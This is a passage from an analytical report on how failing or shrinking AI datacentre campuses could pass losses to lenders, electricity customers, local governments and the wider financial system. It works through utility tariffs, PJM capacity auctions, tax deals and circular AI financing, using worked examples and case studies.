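The most important terms are often hard to find. Hyperion's bonds were sold privately, so the full documents didn't have to be public. Outsiders know that Meta's guarantee has a cap, but the payment at each renewal date also depends on the promised value and the conditions attached. Meta's annual accounts are a good place to start, because American accounting rules require companies to describe the guarantees they give on leased property. The terms on delay and overruns also need checking, preferably in S&P's own report, since the public summary comes from a blogger.

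A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose more, as Nscale has done. But American rules let companies black out commercially sensitive parts of the contracts they file, which may include prices and deadlines. Building contracts rarely become public, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a campus is being built for a fixed price or how much the builder would owe for finishing late.

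Lenders and regulators can ask for these documents, and a reporter or analyst can ask the companies directly. A useful request covers the budget above which any overrun guarantee applies, the date rent starts, the delivery deadline after which the tenant may leave, and the cap and promised value for each year.

Anyone who can't get the answers can still work out the range of possible losses. In the $30 billion example, the lenders lose nothing if the guarantee covers the full gap and $9 billion if it pays nothing. A lender who would make the loan in one case but not the other should read the guarantee before deciding.

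## Estimating what electricity customers could pay

The electricity customers around a campus sign none of the contracts in section 7, but the campus can still cost them money. They may have to pay for power stations and lines that a utility built for it, and its demand may raise the price of their power.

### How the cost of a plant reaches bills

A regulated utility has a monopoly in its area, and a state commission sets its prices. When the utility builds a power station, the commission normally lets it charge customers for the cost over the plant's life, plus a return for the investors who paid for it:

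Annual charge = depreciation + (rate of return × cost not yet recovered) + fuel and upkeep

Suppose a utility spends $3 billion on gas plants for a datacentre and writes them off over 30 years. Depreciation is $100 million a year, and an 8% return adds $240 million in the first year, so the plants cost $340 million that year before fuel and upkeep. The datacentre has a 15-year contract and pays all of this while the contract lasts. If it leaves when the contract ends, the utility still has $1.5 billion to recover, and the commission will usually let it collect the money from its other customers. If there are a million of them, that is $1,500 each on average, or about $2,500 if they pay it off over the next 15 years with the 8% return included. Households would usually pay less than the average, because shops and factories use more power.

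These figures assume that nobody else wants the power. If other demand has grown, the plants may be worth more than the $1.5 billion still owed. If new buyers cover 60% of that debt, the bill falls to $600 per customer. But the weak demand for AI that would make a datacentre leave could also leave nearby utilities with surplus plants. The original utility's plants would then become stranded assets, meaning they lost their use before the utility recovered their cost.

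The loss is larger if the datacentre leaves early or never arrives. This table shows the average bill per customer under three kinds of contract, for the same $3 billion of plants and before any new buyer is found.

| When the datacentre leaves | It pays nothing more | It pays for three more years | It pays until year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it opens | $3,000 | $2,700 | $1,500 |
| After 5 years | $2,500 | $2,200 | $1,500 |
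| After 10 years | $2,000 | $1,700 | $1,500 |
| After 15 years | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

Even the strictest of these contracts leaves $1,500, because it ends halfway through the plants' life. The simplest remedy is to write the plants off over 15 years, which would raise the first-year charge from $340 million to $440 million and leave nothing at the end. The extra $100 million is about 1% of the yearly revenue that the campus in section 6 needs, so a datacentre company that refuses to pay it is probably unsure it will stay.

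A campus that shrinks causes a smaller version of the same problem. If it uses 60% of the power it planned to and pays only for that, other customers must cover $136 million of the first year's $340 million. Many utilities therefore now have large-load tariffs, which are special terms for very big customers and can include minimum payments, long contracts, deposits and exit fees.

### V.C. Summer

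Customers in South Carolina are still paying for two reactors that never produced any electricity. The private utility SCE&G owned 55% of the project at the V.C. Summer nuclear station, and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper owned the rest. In 2008 they expected the reactors to cost $9.8 billion. A 2007 state law let SCE&G charge customers for financing costs during construction, and recover its spending even if it abandoned the project, as long as it had acted prudently.

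SCE&G raised its rates nine times under that law. Its contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in March 2017, and the owners abandoned the reactors that July after spending about $9 billion. By then, charges for the project made up about 18% of a typical SCE&G bill, and customers had paid roughly $2 billion. Finishing the reactors would have brought the total cost to more than $20 billion, about twice the budget. That overrun is close to the average for reactors in section 2.

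Several parties shared the loss. Toshiba paid the owners about $2.2 billion under a guarantee like the one at Vogtle (section 7). Shareholders of SCE&G's parent company, SCANA, lost much of their investment, and Dominion Energy bought the company in 2019. A class action settlement gave SCE&G's customers about $2 billion, of which only $115 million was cash and the rest was lower future bills. Even so, under the plan that regulators approved, customers would pay about $2.3 billion more over 20 years. Together with the $2 billion they had already paid, that is about $6,000 for each of SCE&G's roughly 700,000 customers.

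Santee Cooper had no shareholders to absorb any of its share. Its customers received $520 million in a separate settlement. Dominion paid $320 million of that, and Santee Cooper paid the other $200 million.

The law determined how the loss would be divided long before anyone knew there would be one. For a new plant, an assessor should therefore check whether the state lets a utility charge customers for plants still under construction and recover the cost of abandoned ones. The assessor should also ask for independent progress reports. In 2016 the engineering firm Bechtel told the owners that their schedule was unrealistic, but the public didn't see its report until after the project had collapsed.

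The loss at Summer came from construction, whereas a datacentre can strand a plant that the utility finished on time and on budget. A finished gas plant can sell power to someone else, so the loss should usually be a smaller share of the plant's cost than it was at Summer.

### Four arrangements

The protection that customers get varies widely between states.

| | Contract length | Minimum payment | Security | Main gap |
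|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entergy's plants for Meta, Louisiana | 15 years | Covers the yearly cost of the plants | Guarantee from Meta, with a charge for leaving early | The plants should last 30 years or more |
| Georgia Power's expansion | Set in each contract | Set in each contract | Set in each contract | The utility is building partly for customers who haven't signed |
| AEP Ohio's tariff | 12 years, including up to 4 years of build-up | 85% of the power requested | Proof of financial strength or collateral, and an exit fee | Covers wires but not power stations |
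| We Energies' tariff, Wisconsin | At least 15 years | Full cost of the generation the customer signs up for | Cash or bank credit if rated below A− | Transmission |

The Louisiana deal closely resembles the $3 billion example. In August 2025 regulators approved three gas plants of about 2.3 GW for Meta's Hyperion campus, costing about $3.2 billion. If Entergy writes them off evenly over 30 years, $1.6 billion will remain when Meta's contract ends, or about $1,450 for each of Entergy's 1.1 million customers in the state. All customers also share the cost of a transmission line, which is about $550 million. Meta may well renew, since Hyperion is one of its largest sites, but it doesn't have to.

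Entergy's budget is also only about $1,400 per kilowatt, well below the 2025 average for such plants given in section 2. The company may have secured its turbines before prices rose. An assessor should still find out whether Meta's payments would rise with an overrun, because 15 years of payments based on the original budget would leave customers with part of the extra cost.

Georgia's risk is much larger. In December 2025 regulators let Georgia Power add about 10 GW, mostly to serve datacentres, at a construction cost of more than $16 billion. The commission's staff had earlier advised approving only about a third of it outright, because much of the forecast demand came from customers who hadn't signed contracts. Georgia Power promised that the new customers' payments would lower a typical household's bill by at least $8.50 a month from 2029. Staff had warned that bills could rise by $20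 a month or more if the demand didn't appear. Rules from January 2025 let the utility set stricter terms for customers above 100 MW, but each contract is separate and outsiders see little of it. An assessor should ask the commission how much of the 10 GW is covered by contracts that require customers to pay.

AEP Ohio's tariff shows how far requests for datacentre connections fall when they cost money. Requests totalled about 30 GW before regulators approved the tariff in July 2025, and about 13 GW afterwards. But AEP Ohio owns power lines, not power stations, so a datacentre that leaves early pays it for unused lines and owes nothing for the generation that other companies built or kept open. AEP Ohio's customers also pay PJM's capacity prices, which no utility tariff in Ohio controls.

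Wisconsin has the strictest terms of the four. Datacentres could expand We Energies' system by half or more within five years, according to the decision quoted by Clean Wisconsin (2026), an environmental group. The utility had proposed an option letting datacentres pay only 75% of the cost of new generation. Regulators removed it, set a minimum term of 15 years and lowered the tariff's size threshold from 500 MW to 100 MW (Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Overhauls We Energies' Data Center Tariff* (2026)). A datacentre company that leaves early must still pay the full cost of the generators built for it, according to VernonReporter's *Wisconsin regulators* (2026). The contract should say whether "full cost" includes the years after the 15-year term.

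Oracle objected to the rule on security, which requires companies rated below A− to post cash or a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay). Oracle, which was rated BBB, told regulators that it would need a letter of credit for more than $7 billion, which could cost more than $100 million a year (Wisconsin Public Radio's *We Energies, Oracle Want Looser Financial Protections for Data Centers* (2026)). The widely reported $100 million is therefore Oracle's own estimate of a yearly fee, which would total more than $1.5 billion over 15 years. The yearly fee would still be only about 1% of the annual cost of owning a 1.3 GW campus, on Epoch AI's figures.

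Oracle asked to post about $700 million and rely on its own guarantee for the rest. That guarantee would protect customers if the campus closed, but not if Oracle failed. On 9 July 2026, seven weeks after the final decision, S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade. The commission refused to reopen the case, and Oracle dropped its lawsuit in August (Kiefer, 2026, *Oracle Drops Lawsuit Opposing Wisconsin Data Center Credit Rules*). We Energies told investors that the rule didn't threaten the project, which weakens the utility's earlier argument that strict security would drive companies away.

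Transmission is the main gap in Wisconsin. A commissioner estimated that We Energies' existing customers would pay $63 million for datacentre lines by 2027 and nearly $100 million by 2028 (VernonReporter). Federal regulators control much of how American Transmission Co. (ATC) charges for its lines, so the state commission could only add a minimum payment as a stopgap. In August 2026, ATC and We Energies asked the state to approve a plan for these costs (Schulz, 2026, *American Transmission Co., We Energies Seek State Approval for Data Center Costs*). Microsoft and consumer advocates said the plan fell short (Kiefer, 2026, *Microsoft challenges ATC plan for data center transmission costs*).

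### How a forecast raises prices

Electricity customers in parts of the United States can pay more because of datacentres that have not been built. PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to make sure there will be enough power at peak times. Power station owners offer capacity, normally three years ahead, and PJM buys enough to meet its demand forecast. PJM pays every seller in an area the same price, so a higher forecast raises the price of all the capacity it buys there.

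Suppose PJM needs 130,000 MW at a price of $100 per megawatt per day, which costs $4.7 billion a year. A forecast of 5,000 MW of new datacentres pushes the price to $200 and the total to $9.9 billion. If the datacentres open, they pay less than $0.4 billion of that, and existing customers pay $4.7 billion more than before. If the datacentres never open, existing customers also pay the datacentres' share.

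PJM's auctions have followed this pattern since 2024. Monitoring Analytics, an independent company that checks PJM's markets for abuse, reran each auction without datacentres to see how much they had added to the cost. In the 2025–26 auction, datacentres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total. Demand that PJM had forecast but that didn't yet exist accounted for about $7.7 billion, more than doubling the cost on its own (Kelly-Detwiler (2025), in *Insufficient Data Center Load Forecasting Likely a Big Part of PJM's Problem*). The $9.3 billion comes to about $140 for each of the 67 million people in the region, though businesses pay part of it.

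| Year from June | Price per MW per day | Total cost | Added by datacentres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2bn | – |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7bn | $9.3bn (64%) |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1bn | $7.3bn (45%) |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4bn | $6.5bn (40%) |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4bn | $6.3bn (38%) |

The prices come from *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a New Jersey regulator's report. The monitor's figures come from Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) and, for the latest auction, from Utility Dive.

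Since the 2026–27 auction, a price cap has limited how much extra demand can add to the cost, so the falling percentages don't mean that datacentres matter less. Without the cap, the 2027–28 auction would have cost $26.3 billion, according to Monitoring Analytics. About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that datacentres added that year came from ones not yet built.

The monitor's figures are good evidence that datacentres raised the price, but other things contributed. In 2024 PJM cut the capacity it credits to most types of power station, and several coal plants closed. Datacentres pushed the price up so far partly because supply was already tight. PJM (2026) notes that the auction total overstates what customers pay, since some utilities own their power stations or have bought power in advance. According to Monitoring Analytics, capacity accounted for only about a third of the rise in PJM's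 wholesale power costs in 2025. Energy, which became more expensive mainly because of fuel, accounted for about 60%. An assessor shouldn't blame datacentres for the whole increase in a household's bill.

The forecasts now look too high. PJM fell about 6,800 MW short of its target in the 2028–29 auction and planned a special purchase to fill the gap. By November 2026, utilities had cut their forecasts for large customers so much that the purchase could be as small as 630 MW (Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Lower forecasts might not have reduced the 2028–29 price, because PJM would still have been slightly short and the price would probably still have reached the cap. They matter more for the next auction, which consumer advocates and the monitor have asked PJM to postpone from December until it takes datacentres out of the forecast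 (Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

The monitor wants datacentre companies to bring their own new power stations or buy from new ones in a separate auction, with 15-year contracts that no other customer has to back. PJM plans a single purchase, with the costs charged to the large customers that cause them, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). PJM says its plan depends on states protecting their own customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). The monitor's version is safer for households, because under PJM's plan a utility or supplier could still end up with the bill if a datacentre company failed.

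### When a large customer lowers bills

A big new customer can also make power cheaper for everyone else. Much of a utility's spending on power stations and lines stays the same however much it sells, so the cost per kilowatt-hour falls as sales rise. Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year of these fixed costs and sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours, so the fixed costs come to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A campus that draws 1 GW all year would buy 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours and, at the same 5 cents, contribute $438 million. Other customers gain if serving the campus adds less than that to the utility's annual fixed costs.

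A new 1.2 GW gas plant, which includes some reserve capacity, would cost $2.6 billion at the 2025 average price and add about $293 million to costs in its first year. Other customers would benefit because the average cost would fall to 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the campus also needed $1.5 billion of new lines, the total first-year cost would reach $463 million and other customers would be slightly worse off. Even without the lines, they would be worse off if the campus used and paid for only 60% of its power, because it would contribute $263 million, less than the plant's first-year cost.

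The evidence fits this arithmetic. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that states where electricity demand grew most between 2019 and 2024 tended to see prices fall after inflation, but many of those utilities had spare capacity, and gas plants and transformers were cheaper then. Virginia has more datacentres than any other state. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* cites a 2024 study for the state legislature, which found that datacentres were paying their full cost of service but estimated that future construction could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill.

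Bloomberg Law's *Oracle, OpenAI Approved to Power Michigan Data Center* (2025) reported that Michigan's regulators found the contracts for the Saline Township campus would bring "a net financial benefit" to other customers. The utility had asked for expedited approval, which gave opponents less chance to test its figures.

A claimed saving also depends on what it is compared with. A We Energies executive said the utility's original proposal would save customers $1.5 billion, but that was compared with charging datacentres ordinary industrial rates. The figure didn't show that customers would be better off than if the datacentres had gone elsewhere. A regulator should ask for that comparison too, and for a version in which the campus uses only 60% of its planned power.

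### On-site power and promises to pay

On-site generation moves most of the risk of a stranded power station from electricity customers to the campus's investors. If Project Jupiter closes, electricity customers will not have to pay for its fuel cells. The remaining risk to customers depends mainly on whether the campus also has a grid connection. If a campus relies on the grid as backup for its own plant, someone has to keep capacity ready. For 1 GW, that would cost about $119 million a year at PJM's latest price, and other customers will pay it unless the campus does. A campus with no connection avoids this cost, but it also contributes nothing to the grid's fixed costs. Developers buying turbines for their own sites also compete with utilities for them, which raises the price of the plants that other customers pay for.

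In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a pledge at the White House to protect electricity customers from the cost of datacentres' energy and infrastructure. The head of PJM's market monitor told Utility Dive that companies can't keep the pledge under PJM's current rules, because the auctions raise everyone's price whatever a company intends. Other customers could therefore be worse off even if a company paid all its own bills.

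Promises are also less precise than contracts. Oracle and OpenAI had said they would cover all the electricity costs of their projects, but they expected the public to share the cost of transmission lines for their Wisconsin campus, according to Wallstreetcn. Meta has offered to underwrite nearly $200 million of lines and substations at Beaver Dam, also in Wisconsin (Wisconsin Public Radio). Regulators can write a specific sum like this into an agreement and enforce it.

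In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025) proposed that regulators test such promises by making datacentre developers guarantee their power payments with bonds or insurance, so that the market puts a price on the risk of default. Oracle's estimate in Wisconsin gives a rough idea of that price, about 1.4% of the guaranteed sum each year. If a developer says the risk to customers is negligible but can't find a bank or insurer willing to cover it at a similar rate, regulators have good reason to refuse to let the utility build.

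## Estimating what a town, county or state could lose

A campus can also cause shortfalls in public budgets. A county may build roads and water mains for a project that never opens, or come to depend on taxes from one that later shrinks. A state may give up more tax than the campus brings in. The tax agreement, the local capital plan and the terms of any bonds contain most of what a treasurer needs to estimate these losses.

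### How the tax deals work

A tax abatement reduces or cancels the property tax on a building or its equipment for some years. Under a payment in lieu of taxes, the company pays an agreed sum each year instead. A sales-tax exemption lets the company buy servers, cooling equipment and generators free of sales tax, and Virginia's also covers replacements. According to News From The States, 38 states offer tax incentives specifically for datacentres.

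Companies often use industrial revenue bonds to avoid property tax. The county issues bonds to pay for the project, and the buyer is usually the company itself, an affiliate or its lender. The county takes legal title to the campus and leases it back to the company for a rent that matches the bond payments. Because the county owns the campus, nobody owes property tax on it. One New Mexico county's policy, published on eCode360, allows this exemption for as long as the bonds are outstanding, up to 30 years.

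The county normally promises bondholders only the rent the company pays. If the company stops paying, bondholders can claim the project but not the county's other income. A treasurer who has checked that the county hasn't also pledged its own taxes should therefore count the lost tax, not the face value of the bonds.

### A stage-by-stage estimate

The estimate takes five steps.

1. Forecast the taxes and payments for each year, with buildings and equipment listed separately.
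2. Work out what the campus would pay without the deal. The difference is the tax given up.
3. List the public money needed for roads, water, sewers, schools and extra services.
4. List any debt that the government must repay from its own taxes.
5. Repeat the sum for a project that stops before construction, during it, and a few years after opening.

Net result = taxes and payments received − extra services − public works

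The forecast depends heavily on local tax rules. JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's legislature, calculated that the same $150 million of computer equipment would bring a county between $0.4 million and $10.8 million in tax revenue over five years, depending on its tax rate and how fast it writes down the equipment's value.

Suppose a county spends $60 million on roads, a water main and a school to support a campus that takes two years to build. Construction brings in $3 million of tax a year. The finished campus pays $20 million a year in tax, after a tax deal that gives up another $15 million, and needs $4 million a year of extra services.

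| When the project stops | Received | Extra services | Public works | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before building starts | – | – | $60m | −$60m |
| After one year of building | $3m | – | $60m | −$57m |
| Three years after opening | $66m | $12m | $60m | −$6m |
| Ten years after opening | $206m | $40m | $60m | +$106m |

Excluding interest, the county breaks even almost three and a half years after opening. If it borrowed the $60 million over 20 years at 4%, it would owe $4.4 million a year whether or not the campus opened. The loan pays for the works, so adding it to their cost would count the same money twice.

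The table leaves out the tax the county gave up, because a company that went elsewhere would have paid nothing. After ten years the county is $106 million better off than it would have been without the campus. But if the company would have come without the deal, the county is $150 million worse off than it could have been. The forecast therefore needs an estimate of how likely the company was to come anyway.

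The risk from timing is the easiest to reduce. The county loses little from an early cancellation if the developer pays for the works, or if the county builds them only as construction reaches agreed stages.

### Doña Ana County

In September 2025 the commissioners of Doña Ana County, New Mexico, voted 4–1 to approve up to $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds for Project Jupiter, the campus whose delays section 4 describes (KVIA, *Doña Ana County Commissioners approve Borderplex IRBs amid public outcry*). The county's bond attorney, Chris Muirhead, said the amount matched the company's expected investment (Salas 2025, *BOCC approve inducement for $165 billion for AI data center*). He told Accounting Today that the $165 billion "is not a debt of Doña Ana County" (*AI data centers near tax break with $165B of phantom debt*).

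The county's stake is mainly in property tax. A presentation on the New Mexico Legislature's *Data Centers* incentives divides the bonds into $21 billion for real estate and $144 billion for equipment. The company would pay $12 million a year, or $360 million over 30 years, while the bare land yields $55,427 a year in tax. The developers also agreed to provide $50 million for water and wastewater infrastructure, bringing the promised total to about $410 million. Because the annual payment is flat, inflation will reduce its value. At a 5% discount rate, the 30 payments are worth about $185 million today.

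The same presentation values the 1,200 acres at $4,025 each, so today's tax is about 1.15% of the land's value. At that rate, the company would otherwise owe about $241 million a year on $21 billion of real estate, and the $12 million payment is 5% of that. The equipment appears to add nothing to the payment. If a tenth of it were on site and taxable at full value, the company would owe another $165 million a year.

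These sums are the most the county and its schools could be giving up, because the buildings will take years to finish and the developers might have gone elsewhere if charged the full tax. But the gap is so wide that the deal would be a poor one if there had been even a modest chance of the developers accepting a smaller discount.

STACK Infrastructure (2025), one of the developers, says that the county spends no taxpayer money and that the payments are guaranteed. A treasurer should ask whether the full $12 million is due if only part of the campus opens, and which company guarantees the payments, since a project company's guarantee may be worth little if the project fails (section 7).

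The Albuquerque Journal reported that revenue from gross receipts tax, New Mexico's version of sales tax, rose by $4.2 million in a single December, and linked the increase to the start of construction. That is more than a third of the yearly payment. The extra revenue will end when the builders leave, so the county should spend it on one-time purchases.

### Mount Pleasant

Mount Pleasant, a village in south-eastern Wisconsin, spent heavily on a project that then shrank. In 2017 the electronics manufacturer Foxconn promised a $10 billion factory with 13,000 jobs, and the state offered about $3 billion in incentives. In 2021 Foxconn cut the plan to $672 million and 1,454 jobs. The state lost little of the $3 billion, because most of it was tax credits that Foxconn could claim only by investing and hiring. The village and Racine County were much more exposed, because they had pledged up to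 about $764 million and had bought land and built roads and water mains before there was a factory to tax.

The village and county's main protection was Foxconn's agreement to pay property tax on at least $1.4 billion of value from 2023, however little it built. At a 2% tax rate, that comes to $28 million a year. If they had borrowed the full $764 million over 20 years at 4%, they would have owed $56 million a year, twice the minimum tax. The state had also promised to help with up to 40% of the village's debt.

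Microsoft later bought much of the land and is building AI datacentres on it, so the roads and water mains now have a user. A county that builds infrastructure for an AI campus can't count on finding a replacement tenant, since they are hardest to find when demand for computing is weak (section 7).

### Loudoun County

Loudoun County, Virginia, has the opposite problem. Its datacentres opened and paid tax, but its budget now depends on them. The county expects $1.3 billion from them this year (Sowers, 2026, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*). JLARC put their share of local tax revenue at 31% in the 2023 fiscal year. *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), an analysis by the civic group Loudoun Coalition, puts it at 45% for 2027 and attributes 69% of the growth in taxes to datacentres. The two shares may be defined slightly differently, but the county's dependence is clearly growing.

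Most of the money comes from tax on equipment, which produced about 78% of datacentre revenue in 2020, according to county figures quoted by NetChoice, an industry group. If that share still holds, equipment tax brings in about $1 billion a year. The rate is $4.15 per $100 of assessed value (Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*). Bisnow reported that a server's taxable value halves after one year, so the county needs companies to keep buying new servers to maintain this revenue.

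The next table shows what happens when companies buy fewer servers. It assumes that the county taxes a server on 50% of its price in the first year, then ten percentage points less each year down to a minimum of 10%, and that companies bought the same amount every year before the cut.

| What companies do | Yearly equipment tax | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Replace servers every five years | $1.00bn | – |
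| Replace servers every seven years | $0.81bn | −19% |
| Buy nothing for one year | $0.73bn | −27% |
| Buy nothing for two years | $0.53bn | −47% |
| Buy nothing for three years | $0.40bn | −60% |

No datacentre closes in any of these cases. A one-year pause would cost Loudoun $270 million, roughly 9% of its local taxes. The first fall in tax revenue might be a little smaller, because fast-growing counties have newer servers, but Loudoun would also lose the growth it had budgeted for. The seven-year case is the most likely. Prince William County (2022), Loudoun's neighbour, had already noticed operators keeping equipment for longer, and the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) describes the same trend.

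Loudoun has already had a mild version of this. Around 2021, the equipment in its datacentres turned out to be worth $10.1 billion, not the $11.2 billion the county had forecast, and Data Center Dynamics put the resulting shortfall at $60 million. County staff suspected chip shortages and other supply problems. The Bacon's Rebellion blog post *Loudoun’s Golden Goose Lays Fewer Eggs* puts the shortfall at less than 3% of general fund revenue and points to the county's AAA credit rating and wealthy residents. A poor rural county with one campus would not have those advantages.

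The county's response has been partly sensible. It set up a fund to cover bad years, and officials considered putting in more than $70 million, though that is only about a quarter of the loss from a one-year pause. It is also paying for more construction with datacentre tax instead of new debt, and it can postpone construction if revenue falls. But it has cut property taxes by about 30% over the past decade, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026). Replacing all the datacentre money would cost each of its roughly 440,000 residents about $3,000 a year.

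### When the main taxpayer goes

Zion, Illinois, lost its main taxpayer when its nuclear power station closed in 1998. The plant's property tax payments fell from about $19 million a year, around half the local total, to less than $2 million. The city and its schools raised tax rates on everyone else, which made it harder to attract new businesses. Spent fuel also stayed on the site. A former datacentre should be easier to reuse because it has power and no radioactive waste. But its tax payments could fall almost as far, because the most valuable equipment is the easiest to remove.

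Jobs would fall earlier, when construction ends. Datacentre companies told JLARC that about 1,500 people work on a typical building at the height of construction, and about 50 once it opens. JLARC estimates that construction supports 59,000 of the 74,000 Virginia jobs that depend on the industry. A county should plan housing and classrooms for the permanent workforce and find temporary space for the rest.

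### What audits have found

States bear most of the cost of sales-tax exemptions, and their early estimates have been far too low. Texas expected to lose $130 million a year but lost more than $1 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Virginia's exemption cost the state $1.6 billion that year, about 16 times early projections. Good Jobs First, an advocacy group that tracks subsidies and wants the exemptions ended, found that Georgia had raised its 2026 estimate by 664% to $2.5 billion, AutoInformed reported. The group also counted at least 14 states that don't disclose their losses, according to Fortune (2026).

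The National Taxpayers Union (2026) replies that exempting datacentre equipment is ordinary tax treatment, because states rarely charge sales tax on business equipment. This is a fair objection to calling all of the forgone tax a subsidy in a state that also exempts other companies' machines, but it is much weaker where ordinary businesses pay sales tax on their computers.

JLARC found that Virginia gets back 48 cents of state revenue for each dollar it gives up through the exemption, slightly better than the 41-cent average for its incentives. Each $1 million of exemption also added an estimated 84 jobs and $6 million of income. That income goes to workers and only some of it reaches the treasury, though a columnist at Cardinal News (2026) called it a 6.1-to-1 return. Most of the jobs are presumably in construction and at suppliers. Operators reported 1,610 net new jobs in fiscal 2025, when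 their tax saving was $1.94 billion, or about $1.2 million per job.

The Virginia Department of Taxation's report is more favourable, estimating that two years of investment will bring in $5.3 billion of state and local tax over five years, 1.7 times the $3.2 billion exempted. But local governments collect $3.6 billion of that. If the state bears 74% of the cost, as in JLARC's 2023 figures, it gives up $2.4 billion and gets back $1.7 billion, or 72 cents per dollar, while local governments give up about $0.9 billion and gain $3.6 billion. Even 72 cents is probably too high for the state. The model counts existing jobs as kept because of the exemption, and adding the two years together appears to count many of those workers twice. The agency that built the model is also responsible for attracting companies to Virginia, so JLARC's 48 cents is the safer figure for a state budget.

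Both results depend on how many datacentres would have come anyway. The department uses JLARC's 2019 estimate that 90% of the investment would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. By the department's figures, state and local governments together gain only if that share is above about 75%. Company representatives told JLARC that the exemption was a key consideration, but they would have a reason to say so. Better evidence of the exemption's influence is that nearly all the main American datacentre markets are in states with an exemption or no sales tax. Even without the exemption, Northern Virginia's fibre network and existing cluster of datacentres would probably have kept some of the investment.

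For a single campus, the cost is easy to estimate:

Sales tax given up = price of exempt equipment × sales-tax rate

The one-gigawatt campus in section 5 has $32 billion of chips and servers. Exempting the first set from a 6% sales tax would cost the state and its localities $1.9 billion, about as much as Virginia's programme cost in fiscal 2025. They would lose a similar sum each time the owner replaced the equipment at the same price. A yearly cap on the exemption would limit that cost, and an expiry date would let legislators reconsider before the next replacement. According to CBPP, a budget research group, lawmakers introduced bills to repeal or restrict datacentre subsidies in at least 25 states in 2026 and passed them in eight. A developer's forecast should therefore also allow for losing the exemption.

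## Following losses through the financial system

The losses described in sections 7 to 9 fall mainly on people connected with one campus. Even if Hyperion's bondholders lost all $27 billion, that would be less than 1% of what investment-grade companies will raise from bonds worldwide in 2026. A failed campus would endanger the financial system only if it set off losses elsewhere. It could do so through the tenants and lenders that many projects share, through suppliers that finance their own customers, or through investors who sell other assets to cover their losses.

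### Shared tenants and lenders

Lending to many campuses protects a fund only if their tenants are unlikely to fail together. Suppose a fund makes ten equal loans, and each campus's tenant has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. If the tenants' failures are independent, the chance that three or more fail that year is about 1 in 1,200. If all ten campuses have the same tenant, the chance that every loan goes bad that year is 1 in 50. The average loss is the same in both cases, so a lender who checks only the average won't see the added risk of a large loss.

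A few companies pay most of the rent on AI campuses, so investors often depend on the same tenant through several investments. Besides its share of Hyperion, Meta owns 20% of a campus in El Paso, Texas. A vehicle called Sopaipilla sold about $12.5 billion of bonds to help build it. When S&P changed its outlook on Meta's rating to negative, it did the same for the vehicles that had borrowed for the two campuses, according to Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*. A negative outlook means only that a downgrade may follow, but the change shows that the vehicles' ratings depend on Meta's. An insurer with $300 million of Meta's own bonds, $400 million of Hyperion's and $200 million of Sopaipilla's would have lent to three borrowers, but all $900 million would depend on Meta.

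CoreWeave's lenders depend heavily on Microsoft, which provided about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. One of CoreWeave's loans runs about two years longer than the average customer contract backing it, so repayment depends partly on customers who haven't signed yet.

Schmedders, a finance professor, points out that a tenant can cause losses without defaulting. If it cut its spending plans, investors could mark down its bonds, its landlords' bonds and its suppliers' shares on the same day. Lenders who had lost money might then refuse to refinance a sound project that had a different tenant.

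### Suppliers who finance their customers

A supplier that has invested in its customer loses in several ways if the customer fails, as Nvidia would if Nscale failed (section 7). Suppose a chipmaker buys $3 billion of shares in an AI lab and lends it $4 billion, and the lab orders chips on which the chipmaker expects to make $5 billion in profit. If the lab fails before buying any chips, and the chipmaker recovers half the loan, it loses $3 billion on the shares, $2 billion on the loan and the $5 billion of expected profit. A supplier that hadn't invested in the lab would have lost only the expected profit, while an investor that wasn't also a supplier would have lost only the $5 billion on the shares and loan.

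For its October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 circular AI deals made since 2023. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), a blog post by two IMF officials, summarises the results. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue, which is about 12 times the current combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that the firms receiving the money carry about $320 billion of the debt, and that a handful of them account for most of the financing and the promised revenue.

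In November the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, put circular financing at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt, as reported in EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026). Her figure probably covers the money provided, whereas the $1.4 trillion covers the sales promised in return, so the two shouldn't be added together or taken as evidence that circular financing has fallen.

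The chipmaker example is too gloomy for a time of shortage, because other customers would take the chips. It fits a general fall in demand much better. Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until 2032 protects CoreWeave's lenders, but Nvidia would have to pay when demand was weak and its own sales were probably falling.

### Forced sales

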